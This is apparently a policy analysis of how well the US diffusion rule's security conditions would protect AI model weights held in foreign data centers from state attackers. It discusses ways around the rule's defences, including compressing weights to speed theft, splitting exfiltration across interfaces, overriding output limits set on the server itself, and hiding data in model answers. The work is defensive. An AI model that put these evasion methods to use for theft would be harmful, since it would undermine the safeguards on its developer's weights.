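NIST covers these attackers in another publication, SP 800-172. It wrote the 2021 edition to protect sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems from advanced persistent threats, which it defines as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. The law firm Wiley associates such attackers with states like China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. A new edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri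 and Ross, 2026), replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026.

The 2021 edition was current when BIS wrote the diffusion rule. It assumes that a capable attacker may get in, and aims to limit what the attacker can do next. Its requirements include having two people approve critical operations, hunting for hidden intruders, misleading them with decoys and restoring systems from trusted copies. It also requires practical exercises for staff and a security operations center. Paragraph 14 of BIS's rule includes both, as AT-2(1) and IR-4(14), though BIS may not have taken them from this edition.

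BIS could have cited SP 800-172 directly, but a reference alone would not have been enough. Pillitteri and Ross write that agencies are not expected to select all of the publication's requirements, and that the choice depends on an agency's mission and its view of the risks. In a draft of the new edition, NIST explains that agencies are meant to write their selections into contracts, for information tied to a critical program or a high value asset. A private developer's weights aren't government information, so no agency would have selected requirements for them, and BIS would have had to do so in the rule.

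### Could tailoring and the threat review fill the gap?

NIST calls its baselines a starting point and expects organizations to tailor them by removing controls that don't apply, setting details such as how often to run a test, and adding controls where the risks are greater. An organization that expects a state attacker is supposed to add controls. On this view, the objection applies to a misuse of FedRAMP High, which paragraph 14 avoided by also requiring a threat review.

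The review required a company to assess an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunities, then the weaknesses of the company's own facility, then the probability of an attack, and finally the consequences. Its security plans had to follow a framework that included all four steps. A company that did this honestly would have concluded that the weights could attract a major intelligence service and that FedRAMP High was not enough. It could then have voluntarily adopted much of SP 800-172.

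Paragraph 14 left the outcome of the threat review to the company. It referred to "an adversary" without specifying which, so a company could have planned for criminals and still completed the review. If a company did name a state, the paragraph set no minimum defense. The yearly attestation covered "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", but the threat review came later in the paragraph. An assessor might have looked at the review anyway, because the High list includes a risk assessment, but the wording didn't require the assessor to judge whether the company had chosen a realistic adversary.

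The company also has too little incentive to pay for protection against states. Suppose it puts the chance of a state theft at 2 percent a year and its own loss at $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would refuse to spend $30 million a year on better security. Most of the harm that worried BIS would have fallen on the United States and its allies, but paragraph 14 said only that a company should express the loss in terms "such as cost in dollars". FIPS 199 ratings do take account of harm to the nation, but paragraph 14 had already fixed the rating at High, so it couldn't rise any further to reflect a more dangerous attacker.

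BIS could have corrected some of this when it reviewed companies' applications to the validated end user (VEU) program, and it could have demanded more from national VEUs. A developer that used License Exception AIA outside the program would have judged its own compliance, so the strength of its threat review would have depended almost entirely on its conscience and its fear of losing the model.

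### What state attackers have done to comparable systems

The closest evidence of how a compliant data center would have fared comes from government networks and large commercial clouds. In the best-known cases, state attackers mostly got in through something that a FedRAMP certificate didn't cover.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update. The attackers went on to exploit a much smaller group, which by the White House's count included nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. FedRAMP did not apply to Orion in these attacks, because it covers cloud services and the victims ran Orion on their own networks. But the agencies' networks had to follow NIST's baselines, which are mandatory for federal systems.

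The High list's checks that software carries a valid signature would have failed, because the poisoned update carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. But SC-7(5), which is on both the Moderate and the High list, should have worked. It blocks network traffic unless someone has approved it. The hidden code needed to contact the attackers over the internet for instructions, and a firewall that blocked Orion's unapproved outgoing traffic would have cut it off. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later confirmed this to Senator Ron Wyden. So a standard control could have stopped a widely admired state operation at its second step, but many victims had not applied it to Orion. A yearly outside test like the one in paragraph 14 might have caught some of those lapses.

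The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud more closely resembles an attack on a data center that holds model weights, because the attackers went after a cloud company's own secrets. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, attributes the theft to Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department published the diffusion rule a year and a half later. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

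The attackers had a signing key, which Microsoft uses to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone with such a key can create passes to other people's accounts. This one dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the attackers use it to open official mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Board finished its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

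No single FedRAMP level covers everything the attackers breached, because Microsoft's commercial and government clouds have held different levels and some of the victims were in the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The level may not have mattered much anyway, since key management is a basic control that is even on FedRAMP's list for Class B, the old Low. If Microsoft had retired the stolen key on schedule and made its systems reject it, the attackers could not have used it in 2023, although they might have stolen a newer one. Listing the control, at any level, didn't ensure that Microsoft carried it out well.

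The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. These findings suggest that state attackers can sometimes be stopped.

The way the theft was discovered supports BIS's demand for a security operations center, but it also shows that such a center depends on the logs available to it. Analysts at the State Department had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for odd patterns of access to mailboxes. It had produced false alarms before, but when it went off in June 2023 they investigated and called Microsoft. They could do this only because the department paid for a premium plan that included the necessary log. Customers with cheaper plans had less information about activity in their own mailboxes.

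The Board also recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create special reviews of certified services after especially serious incidents. It evidently thought that regular assessments were not enough for a cloud that a state had penetrated. Ten months later, BIS adopted the High baseline and relied on a yearly attestation. It also kept a right to audit VEUs, which it could have used to conduct a special review.

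In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another state intrusion, in which Russian intelligence had reached the email of senior staff. The Board mentions that the attackers also got into source code and internal systems. They began by guessing the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor login. All of FedRAMP's lists from Class B up require multi-factor login, but the attackers broke into Microsoft's corporate systems, not a service certified for agencies. Model weights could be exposed in the same way, because paragraph 14 applied to a company's data centers, while the administrators and engineers who can reach the weights often work from an office elsewhere.

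In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The flaws affected servers that customers ran themselves but not the cloud version, so again the breached systems had no FedRAMP certificate. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons was among the victims. FedRAMP High's requirement to install security updates would not have stopped the earliest attacks, because they came before Microsoft had a complete fix. The attackers also copied cryptographic keys from the servers, which could let them back in after the owner had installed the update. A security team could have limited the damage by replacing the keys quickly.

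We can't infer from these cases how often FedRAMP High works, because companies rarely publish the attacks they repel. Suppose a state breaches three certified services and all three breaches become public. The defense stopped 97 percent of the attacks if the state tried a hundred services, but only 25 percent if it tried four. Undetected intrusions create the opposite bias, since they never become public and so make the defense look better than it is. Storm-0558's intrusion might have gone undetected if the State Department had bought the cheaper plan.

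The stronger reason for doubt is therefore that NIST itself says its baselines do not address advanced persistent threats or insiders. FedRAMP and BIS each added controls that narrow the gap, but neither required companies to show that their defenses could withstand a state attacker.

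## Would the access rules stop the weights from being copied out?

The access rules probably would not have kept a state from copying out the weights if it had taken control of the servers running the model. They would have slowed it down, and would probably have stopped most weaker attackers. BIS put the rules in paragraph 15, the only part of its security conditions that deals specifically with AI systems. Their central idea is sensible because the weights file is so large that a company can make a theft take a long time by restricting how much data leaves its servers.

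BIS required companies to:

- follow every best practice in a guide from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the related security goals of CISA
- keep records of how people use the AI systems
- store controlled weights on devices that no other organization uses
- set, monitor and enforce a limit on the output rate, the amount of data per second that can leave, for every interface that gives access to the weights
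- restrict access to a "narrow, well-defined API" wherever the weights could leave in six months or less

An interface here is any connection through which people or programs can reach the weights, even indirectly. A chat service counts because it uses the weights to produce its answers. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that other software may send.

### What the NSA guide says about weights

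The guide is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which NSA wrote with six other agencies from the United States and four allied countries. The agencies meant it as advice, but BIS made following it a condition. The table lists the advice that matters most for preventing theft and how easily an outsider could check it.

| Subject | Advice | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Encrypt them, and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device built to protect keys | Yes |
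| Isolation | "Aggressively isolate" the weights, for example in a protected vault, a highly restricted network zone or an HSM | Partly, because the guide doesn't say how much isolation is enough |
| Hardware | Switch off communication features that the storage doesn't need, and guard against signals that leak from equipment | Partly, because the duty applies only "as feasible" |
| Access | Let only a set of privileged users reach the weights, with two people involved each time | Yes |
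| Interfaces | Return only the data that a task needs | Partly, because the company defines the task |
| Network traffic | Encrypt it with up-to-date protocols | Yes |
| Software | Run models in hardened containers or virtual machines, behind firewalls that admit only approved connections | Yes |

Two-person access is probably the most valuable item. Paragraph 14 lacked it, so paragraph 15 filled a gap. A spy who bribed one administrator or stole one administrator's password would still need a second person to approve a copy.

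The advice on isolation is weaker than it sounds, because a company that sells access to a model has to load the weights onto servers that process customers' requests. In 2024 RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules (HSMs) but specialized for machine learning, which suggests that existing HSMs could not protect the weights while the model was in use.

The CISA goals add little. NSA's guide refers to 15 of them, including unique passwords, separate administrator accounts, divided networks, backups and log collection. It describes the goals as a minimum for all organizations, and a data center that met FedRAMP High would already have done most of this.

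### Could BIS have enforced "all best practices"?

BIS could have enforced some of the access rules. A company would have had little defense if an inspector found an unencrypted copy of the weights, or an administrator who could copy them alone. Other passages in the guide were never meant to be enforceable. The guide tells organizations to "promote a collaborative culture" among their data science, infrastructure and security teams, and BIS formally made this a condition for storing controlled weights abroad.

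The recommendations that NSA qualified are harder cases. NSA tells readers to adapt the practices to their own uses and threats, and warns that some may not suit every environment. It also wrote mainly for organizations running AI systems that others developed, so some of the advice is a poor fit for a developer running its own model. BIS then required compliance with "all" of it. A company that did nothing about signals leaking from its equipment could argue that protection wasn't feasible, so it had followed the guide as written. BIS could reply that "all" left no room for exceptions, but nobody ever had to settle the question.

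It is also unclear who would have checked compliance with paragraph 15, since paragraph 14's yearly attestation didn't cover it. NSA's guide tells companies to hire outside experts for audits and penetration tests, so BIS indirectly required outside testing. But the company could choose what the experts tested, and paragraph 15 didn't require it to send BIS the results.

VEUs faced closer oversight, because BIS could audit them, and they had to keep records for five years and report any requirement they had failed to meet. Exporters using AIA outside the program would have judged their own output limits, so the most technical of their conditions would have been one of the least supervised.

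### Usage logs and dedicated devices

The logging requirement mostly concerns customers. BIS wanted companies to "establish accountability for usage", including the use of outside APIs and fine-tuning tools. These records could reveal a group of accounts collecting suspicious amounts of output. NSA's guide goes further and advises logging the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts.

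Logs are useful against a state attacker only if the attacker can't edit them. An attacker with full control of a server can delete the logs stored on it. NSA advises keeping log data in backup storage that nobody can alter, and BIS adopted the whole guide, so this became a condition too. But an intruder who controls the server from the start may be able to keep an accurate record from reaching the backup.

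In a shared cloud, several customers may rent space on the same machine. A state could rent space next to its target's and try to break through the software that separates them. The rule on dedicated devices removes that opportunity by keeping other organizations off the device.

However, the rule probably covers only long-term storage. A server running the model holds the weights in memory along with customers' prompts, and many of those customers are companies. If "stored" included working memory, BIS's ban on "hosting the data of" other organizations would have made it illegal to sell access to a controlled model from a foreign data center. BIS clearly didn't intend that, because paragraph 7 allowed API access. The weights in memory therefore depend on other defenses.

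### The six-month test in numbers

BIS's test requires a narrow API on any interface that can send data fast enough to copy out the weights in six months or less. If a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each is stored as one byte, the file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 10^12 bytes. Sending it in six months (182.5 days, or about 15.8 million seconds) takes a rate of about 63 kilobytes (kB) per second. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 2 TB and the rate is about 127 kB per second.

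Almost every commercial service would need one. Suppose a text service has 10,000 simultaneous users, each receiving 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at 4 bytes per token. The service sends 2 megabytes (MB) per second, or about 173 gigabytes (GB) a day, enough to carry 1 TB in under six days. That is a realistic amount. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies running models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out each day. To stay below 63 kB per second, the text service could have no more than about 317 users at once. Sound takes up far more data than text, so four simultaneous voice calls at 128 kilobits per second each would exceed the threshold.

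The test therefore sorts interfaces into two groups without capping the data rate of either. BIS did require a cap for every interface, but it based the cap on the interface's "legitimate functionality", so a busier service gets a higher one. If the text service grew to 100,000 simultaneous users, the company could raise the cap to 20 MB per second. At that rate, 1 TB could leave in about 14 hours, so the cap would hardly hinder a thief.

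BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. A company could run ten interfaces at just under 63 kB per second each without needing a narrow API for any of them. Together they could release the weights in about 18 days. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which an attacker compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, perhaps before anyone can react. A limit on the total data leaving the building would have dealt with this better.

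The rule was also unclear about connections inside the data center. At 63 kB per second, loading 1 TB onto a new server would take six months, so the link from the storage devices has to run thousands of times faster. Read literally, the rule allowed this only through a narrow API. A careful company could build one that releases the weights only to a few approved servers. But BIS's examples of such APIs were for inference (the ordinary running of a model) and fine-tuning, neither of which normally involves handing over the whole file. Companies would have had to guess how the rule applied to backups or to moving a model to another site.

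For a busy service, nearly all the protection comes from the API. A narrow API accepts a prompt and returns an answer but has no command for reading the weights file, so a thief with a stolen customer password can't use it to download the file, however high the output rate. BIS also required companies to secure the API against model extraction attacks, which try to reconstruct a model from its answers, although paragraph 7 left companies free to sell access to a customer who might train an imitation. These protections should work well against an outsider who can only send requests, but they stop working if the attacker takes over the server behind the API and can make it put pieces of the weights into its answers.

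### How compression changes the figures

A thief can compress a model's weights before sending them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief can shrink a model much further than a company running it would. The company needs the compressed model to work quickly and accurately, which existing methods can manage up to about fourfold compression. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with more training afterward, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brown and colleagues claim that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss, and that it could shorten a theft from months to days.

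The next table applies those ratios to the one-trillion-parameter model. Both ratios start from two bytes per parameter. The times in the last column assume the thief could use the text service's entire output, which is how BIS's test measures an interface.

| Version of the weights | Size | Rate that takes six months | Text users at that rate | Time to leave at 2 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
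| Two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 127 kB per second | 634 | 11.6 days |
| One byte per parameter | 1 TB | 63 kB per second | 317 | 5.8 days |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 7.9 kB per second | 40 | 17 hours |
| Compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 1.3 kB per second | 6 | 2.8 hours |

In practice, a thief would have to leave most of the output for customers, who would otherwise complain. If only a tenth of the 2 MB per second were available, copying the 1 TB file would take 58 days and the 125 GB file about a week.

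BIS's test is whether "the model weights may be extracted" in six months, but BIS doesn't specify whether a company should assume compression, so it is unclear which row to use. A company that used the 2 TB file could exempt an interface running at just under 127 kB per second. If 16-fold compression works, an attacker could copy the weights out through that interface in about 11 days.

The evidence for such high ratios is still thin. The best result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. After being compressed about 16-fold and repaired, it scored 54.9 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when compressed about tenfold, although it received far less repair training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers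 matched the originals but didn't fully test what the model could still do. They found signs that larger models compress more easily, which would help attackers, but 100-fold compression of a leading model remains unproven.

Even so, BIS could have told companies to assume a reasonable amount of compression. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, so a test based on the full-size file was out of date from the start. Developers can't easily make their models resist compression. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to do so, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3 to 10 percent.

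### Is six months the right window?

A time limit makes sense because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a model copied out over months or years may be worth little by the time the copy is complete. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, a thief who needed more than six months could usually have downloaded an equally good model for free. The six-month limit therefore looks slightly longer than necessary, though BIS chose it 16 months before the estimate.

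But the four-month lag is an average, and open models may catch up more slowly in a specialized skill that matters to an intelligence service. A thief who can reach a model before its release also has more time. If a developer keeps a model in a foreign data center for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, a thief who starts on the first day and takes six months to copy the weights still gets them a month before the equivalent appears.

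The length of the window matters less than how a company measures the file. Shortening the window from six months to four would raise the threshold for the 1 TB file from 63 to 95 kB per second, while measuring a version of the 2 TB file compressed 16-fold would divide its threshold by 16. A longer window also can't replace detection, because an intruder who can stay hidden for years doesn't need a fast connection.

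### An attacker who controls the servers

Everything so far assumes that the limits work. BIS said that an interface must be "unable to exceed" its output rate, but it didn't say which machine should enforce the limit. If the limit is a setting on the server that runs the model, an intruder who takes over that server can change it. A limit enforced by a separate device on the network would be much harder to get around, because the intruder would have to break into that device as well. RAND's list of measures for resisting ordinary state operations includes limits enforced by hardware. Paragraph 15 would have let a company choose either a separate device or the cheaper server setting.

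RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, even well-designed ones. Some thought them extremely useful and possible without much harm to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Brown and colleagues side with the supporters and call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. A company that serves only text can keep its limit low, but one that also produces video needs so much capacity that the limit gives little protection. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send finished images and sound to users, so that the servers with the weights could have a much lower limit.

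A limit on volume also doesn't show whether the data leaving is genuine. Rinberg and colleagues tested a way to check this. A model's answer depends on the prompt, the weights and a random starting number called a seed. A second server that has all three can recompute the answer and look for tokens the model was very unlikely to have chosen. An attacker who hides data in the answers has to change some tokens, and this check can reveal the changes. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs, so the match is never perfect and an attacker could still hide a small amount of data.

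On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with fewer than 1 percent false alarms. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model through a service's answers would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That would satisfy BIS's six-month test, though compressing the file from 1 TB to 125 GB would cut 200 days to 25. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the company one more machine to guard. BIS required companies to monitor how much data leaves, and NSA advised logging outputs, but neither called for recomputing them.

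Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. NSA's guide covers encrypting weights on a disk and as they move across a network. But a chip needs the decrypted numbers to calculate an answer, and an intruder with enough control of the machine may be able to read them from memory. The usual proposal is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's operating system and administrators while the chip works on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step for protecting weights. RAND thought it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

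Neither paragraph 15 nor NSA's guide mentions confidential computing. BIS could fairly hesitate to require an immature technology, but it gave companies a year to comply, and it could have required them to adopt the technology once suitable products existed. Without confidential computing, anyone who fully controlled a server, including an administrator, could reach the weights in usable form. Two-person approval covers requests made through the official system and may not stop someone who can read the memory directly.

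### What a leading developer reported doing

Some of BIS's ideas were close to what Anthropic soon adopted voluntarily. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described new protections for its models, including limits on outbound bandwidth from the computing environments that hold their weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary, and more unusual and experimental than its other measures. It hoped to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

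Anthropic's goal was more ambitious than BIS's. It wanted to lower the limits until they interfered with theft, while BIS let companies set them at whatever level the business needed. Anthropic also reported that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems in order to set the limits, and that this immediately improved its ability to detect intruders. A company following paragraph 15 would have had to review every interface in the same way, and that review might have been the rule's most useful effect.

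Anthropic also required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The employee had to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expired automatically. This is a practical version of NSA's two-person advice, and it shows that a developer could do what BIS was asking.

But Anthropic meant these measures to protect against criminals, corporate spies, terrorists, basic insider threats and untargeted state attacks, and it excluded state programs that specifically target the company. It also said it might eventually have to confine its weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. A foreign data center could not air-gap the copies it was using to serve customers over the internet.

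Paragraph 15 might have helped most in data centers that a developer doesn't run itself. Anthropic required its outside partners to have equivalent security. Its examples included multi-factor login, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone deploys a model, but not limits on outbound bandwidth. BIS would have required an output limit at every foreign facility that stored controlled weights under AIA, whoever operated it.

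## Could the building and the hardware resist a state?

The physical conditions would probably have kept out ordinary burglars and made a break-in riskier for a state. They offered much less protection against equipment tampered with before it arrived, and very little against the government of the country where the data center stood. The building rules, in paragraph 14, applied to every foreign facility that stored controlled weights under License Exception AIA, while the rules on suppliers, shipping and disposal applied only to validated end users (VEUs).

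### Three sections from a military building standard

BIS took its rules for walls, emergency exits and alarms from Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a US military standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence (SCIFs). Companies had to follow only three of the standard's numbered sections. BIS didn't name an edition, but the section numbers fit the current one, the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023). Two of the sections BIS cited, 3-4.6.10 and 3-4.17.3, don't exist in the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2013).

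| Section | What it requires | Related rules that BIS did not cite |
|---|---|---|
| 3-4.4.1, wall variations | Almost nothing: it treats the standard wall drawings as suggestions and explains when builders may exceed them | Walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, with a uniform finish |
| 3-4.6.10, emergency exits | No hardware on the outside, an approved deadbolt, and an alarm that is active around the clock | The main entrance needs a card reader with a keypad, a deadbolt and a combination lock |
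| 3-4.17.3, intrusion detection | Sensors on doors and other openings a person could fit through, motion sensors near the assets, encrypted alarm lines, 24 hours of backup power | Bars or mesh must protect large air ducts |

The wall section BIS cited is a strange choice because it mostly covers changes builders can make without a waiver, such as using thicker studs in a tall wall. Under a different section, a security manager chooses between a standard wall, a reinforced wall and a vault, with a government official's approval. BIS didn't cite that section or appoint an official to approve the choice, so a company could have built a wall of ordinary gypsum board and claimed to comply.

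The section on emergency exits is more useful, because an inspector can check whether a door has a deadbolt. But BIS set a detailed lock standard for the emergency exits and none for the main entrance. Paragraph 14's other controls did call for guards at chosen entrances and for testers to try to get past them.

The alarm section has the most substance, but some of it assumes a US government project. An official must approve the alarm plans. The installation must also follow an industry standard available only to firms that can show involvement in national industrial security, so a data-center operator in India might not have been able to get a copy.

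BIS was stricter about windows than the Department of Defense. It banned them in "server core areas", whereas the Department tells designers to minimize windows but allows them with suitable protection.

Paragraph 14's yearly attestation didn't cover the building rules, so a developer using AIA outside the VEU program could decide for itself whether the walls and alarms were good enough.

### What the full standard requires abroad

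The military standard is much stricter outside the United States. US companies using US citizens must do the general construction, unless the site is on a military base and an official approves other arrangements. In countries in two threat categories, workers with Top Secret clearance must do the finish work, which includes closing up walls and installing light fixtures and offers good opportunities to hide a listening device. By contrast, BIS set no rules about who could build a data center.

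Walls must also be stronger abroad. In the United States, a room where classified material is kept outside safes can have standard walls if other layers of security surround it. The same room abroad needs walls reinforced with metal mesh or plywood, and in one threat category it must be a vault. Such a room is a fair comparison for a data center because weights on a running server are more like papers on a desk than papers in a safe.

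The intelligence agencies' standard, *ICS 705-1*, requires layered security abroad because the threat is greater there. BIS left out this requirement, but the omission probably matters less than it seems, because the Department of Defense accepts a fenced compound with a controlled gate as one way to meet the requirement, and many commercial data centers already have both.

A bigger difference is who controls the site. Under a federal regulation, *§ 2001.43*, agencies that store classified information abroad must keep it in facilities the US government controls, unless a treaty or international agreement provides otherwise. The diffusion rule required only that a private company from a listed country own or operate the facility holding controlled weights.

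### Can a team get in and out within 15 minutes?

BIS let companies choose between round-the-clock guard patrols and a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 15 minutes also applied to patrols, and BIS didn't say how often guards had to pass each point. If a guard passes a door once an hour, an intruder who has watched the route has most of an hour before the next visit.

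A 15-minute limit on guards' response is not unusual. *SCIF Briefing* (2020) describes an older US standard that required guards to reach certain intelligence rooms abroad within 10 minutes, with a reserve force behind them. The extra five minutes matter less than how long the walls and doors can hold, and BIS set no minimum for that. If intruders set off an alarm at the fence and take 5 minutes to get through the building's doors, they have 10 minutes inside before guards arrive at 15 minutes. If the doors held for 20 minutes, the guards would get there first.

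Ten minutes may not be enough to copy the weights, because a 1-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte per second. The intruders could take the storage devices instead, but the encryption that paragraph 15 required would make them useless without the keys.

Planting a device takes far less time, since RAND's $180 remote-control cable only has to be plugged in. The guards might arrive to find an open door and nobody inside. Unless the company searched every machine the intruders could have reached, the break-in would succeed even though the alarm and guards had worked as intended.

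A state team would prefer not to set off the alarm, so it might copy a technician's badge. It could also trigger false alarms every night until the guards stopped hurrying to respond. Paragraph 14 still makes such an operation riskier because sensors and guards give the team more chances to make a mistake, which matters to a state that wants to stay hidden. The rule is much better suited to stopping thieves from stealing chips, because removing heavy equipment takes time.

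### Signals that leak from equipment

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a nearby eavesdropper can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. The US government calls the study and control of these signals TEMPEST. Under the Department of Defense standard, every project needs a TEMPEST review by a certified government employee, who may recommend shielded walls, filters on power lines or more distance between cables. A site may need extra protection if it is abroad, off a military base, close to a foreign organization or next door to a tenant from outside the government, and a rented hall in a foreign city could meet all four conditions.

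BIS cited none of these sections. The rules for emergency exits mention TEMPEST protection, but only where a review has recommended it, and BIS didn't provide for a review. That left only the NSA guide's advice in paragraph 15, which was to guard against leaking signals "as feasible". *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of widely used standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that they rarely recommend enough protection against such signals outside classified settings.

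An eavesdropper probably threatens the weights indirectly, by stealing the key that encrypts them. If the eavesdropper could collect 1 kilobyte of clean data per second, a 1-terabyte file of weights would take almost 32 years, but a 32-byte key would take a fraction of a second. The attacker would still need another way to get the encrypted file, and the signals of thousands of servers would be hard to separate. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are, so it is hard to say how much security BIS gave up here.

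BIS weakened its requirements very little by leaving out most of the military standard's rules on sound. Those rules aim to stop people outside from accidentally overhearing conversations, not to defeat a deliberate listener. An overheard password could help an intruder, but a model with a trillion weights has far too many to leak through speech.

### Implants in servers and firmware

An attacker who can't get into the building may be able to tamper with equipment before the company installs it. Four of the conditions deal with hardware.

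| Paragraph | Requirement | Needed to store weights under AIA? |
|---|---|---|
| 14(d) | Have software and hardware mechanisms "to detect and defeat tampering" | Yes |
| 3 | End dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies headquartered in restricted destinations, and on equipment and services that US telecoms regulators list as security risks | No |
| 16 | Keep a chain of custody during shipping, inspect deliveries, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days | No |
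| 17 | Wipe and dispose of old chips in a verifiable way | No |

Paragraph 14(d) sets an ambitious goal but doesn't say how to test whether a company has met it or which parts the company had to check. A server contains many small computers besides its main processors, and each runs firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The Foundation for American Innovation is especially concerned about baseboard management controllers, which let administrators control servers remotely. It warns that an attacker who takes over the management systems could spread across a whole cluster. The foundation's survey is about data centers that train models, which the diffusion rule mostly kept in allied countries, but servers that only run models also have these controllers.

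A company could have met 14(d) with machines that won't start unless their firmware carries the maker's digital signature. This stops a courier from installing altered firmware, but it doesn't help if a state has broken into the maker's systems, as Russia did at SolarWinds.

Paragraph 3 would have reduced this danger for VEUs, but it depended on where a supplier was headquartered. A Taiwanese company could have assembled its networking equipment in China and still passed. A motherboard or power supply from a Chinese company could also have passed if it wasn't on the regulators' list.

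Paragraph 16 covered the journey from the chip supplier to the data center, when hardware may sit in a warehouse for days, but not tampering at the factory. An attack may also begin as soon as someone switches the server on, long before the 30-day deadline, although the inspection on delivery might have caught a crude implant earlier.

A company outside the VEU program still had to inspect equipment for tampering, under the NIST controls behind FedRAMP High, but it did not have to avoid particular suppliers or track shipments. BIS could easily have added paragraphs 3 and 16 to the list of conditions for storing weights. Paragraph 17 matters less here because BIS wrote it to keep old chips from forbidden users, and NIST's controls already require companies to wipe the storage devices that hold the weights.

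### Cooling and power controls

Data centers also depend on computers that run their cooling, power and locks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that foreign adversaries may attack these systems, and gives an example from another industry. In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, so the affected stores had to throw away stock.

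The same attack on a data center would shut down servers but wouldn't by itself copy any weights. However, if the cooling controls share a network with the servers, a thief could use them to reach the servers. A thief could also pose as a repair technician when a hall overheats, because staff may check the identities of technicians called in at short notice less carefully than usual.

The Department of Defense requires designers of intelligence rooms to secure these controls under a separate standard, UFC 4-010-06. According to HPAC Engineering's *Design Guidance for Cybersecuring Facility-Related Control Systems*, that standard came out in September 2016, more than eight years before BIS issued the diffusion rule, but BIS didn't cite it. BIS did require a company's "datacenters" to comply with NIST's catalogue, and an inspector could have argued that a data center includes its air conditioning.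 A company could have answered that FedRAMP certifies cloud services rather than cooling equipment.

WilmerHale recommends switching off remote access by default, separating the building's networks from the customers', and finding out who writes the firmware for the cooling and power equipment. These are ordinary good practices that BIS could have required without borrowing anything from the intelligence agencies.

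### What if the host government wants the weights?

Everything so far assumes the local authorities are on the company's side. A host government that wants the weights has options that no foreign spy has. Its customs officers can hold a crate of servers for a week, and the company can't insist on an unbroken chain of custody. Its courts can order a local employee to hand over a password. It can cut off the power and tap the cables, although encryption should protect most of what they carry. The guards who respond to an alarm within 15 minutes are subject to its laws and may be its own police.

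BIS addressed seizure only briefly, in paragraph 14(c), which required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips". Such procedures can help against a creditor, a corrupt local official or a gang. Staff can learn to check a warrant, call a lawyer and alert headquarters, and the delay may give diplomats time to step in. But if a government sends soldiers with trucks, a private company can keep them from taking working chips only by disabling or destroying the chips first. Few managers would order that because of a rumor, since 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

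Diplomacy offered more protection than procedures did. Under paragraph 12, a company could become a national VEU only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either side ended the arrangement. A government that seized a data center would therefore have risked its future supply of chips. That risk was a good reason not to seize one by force, but it gave less protection against an intelligence service that secretly recruited the guard company and copied the weights, because the United States might never find out. AIA also did not require such an arrangement for storing weights.

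For most host countries, secret copying therefore seems a more realistic danger than open seizure. The building rules protect least against copying, because the people who are supposed to enforce them may be helping the thief.

### The March 2026 drone strikes

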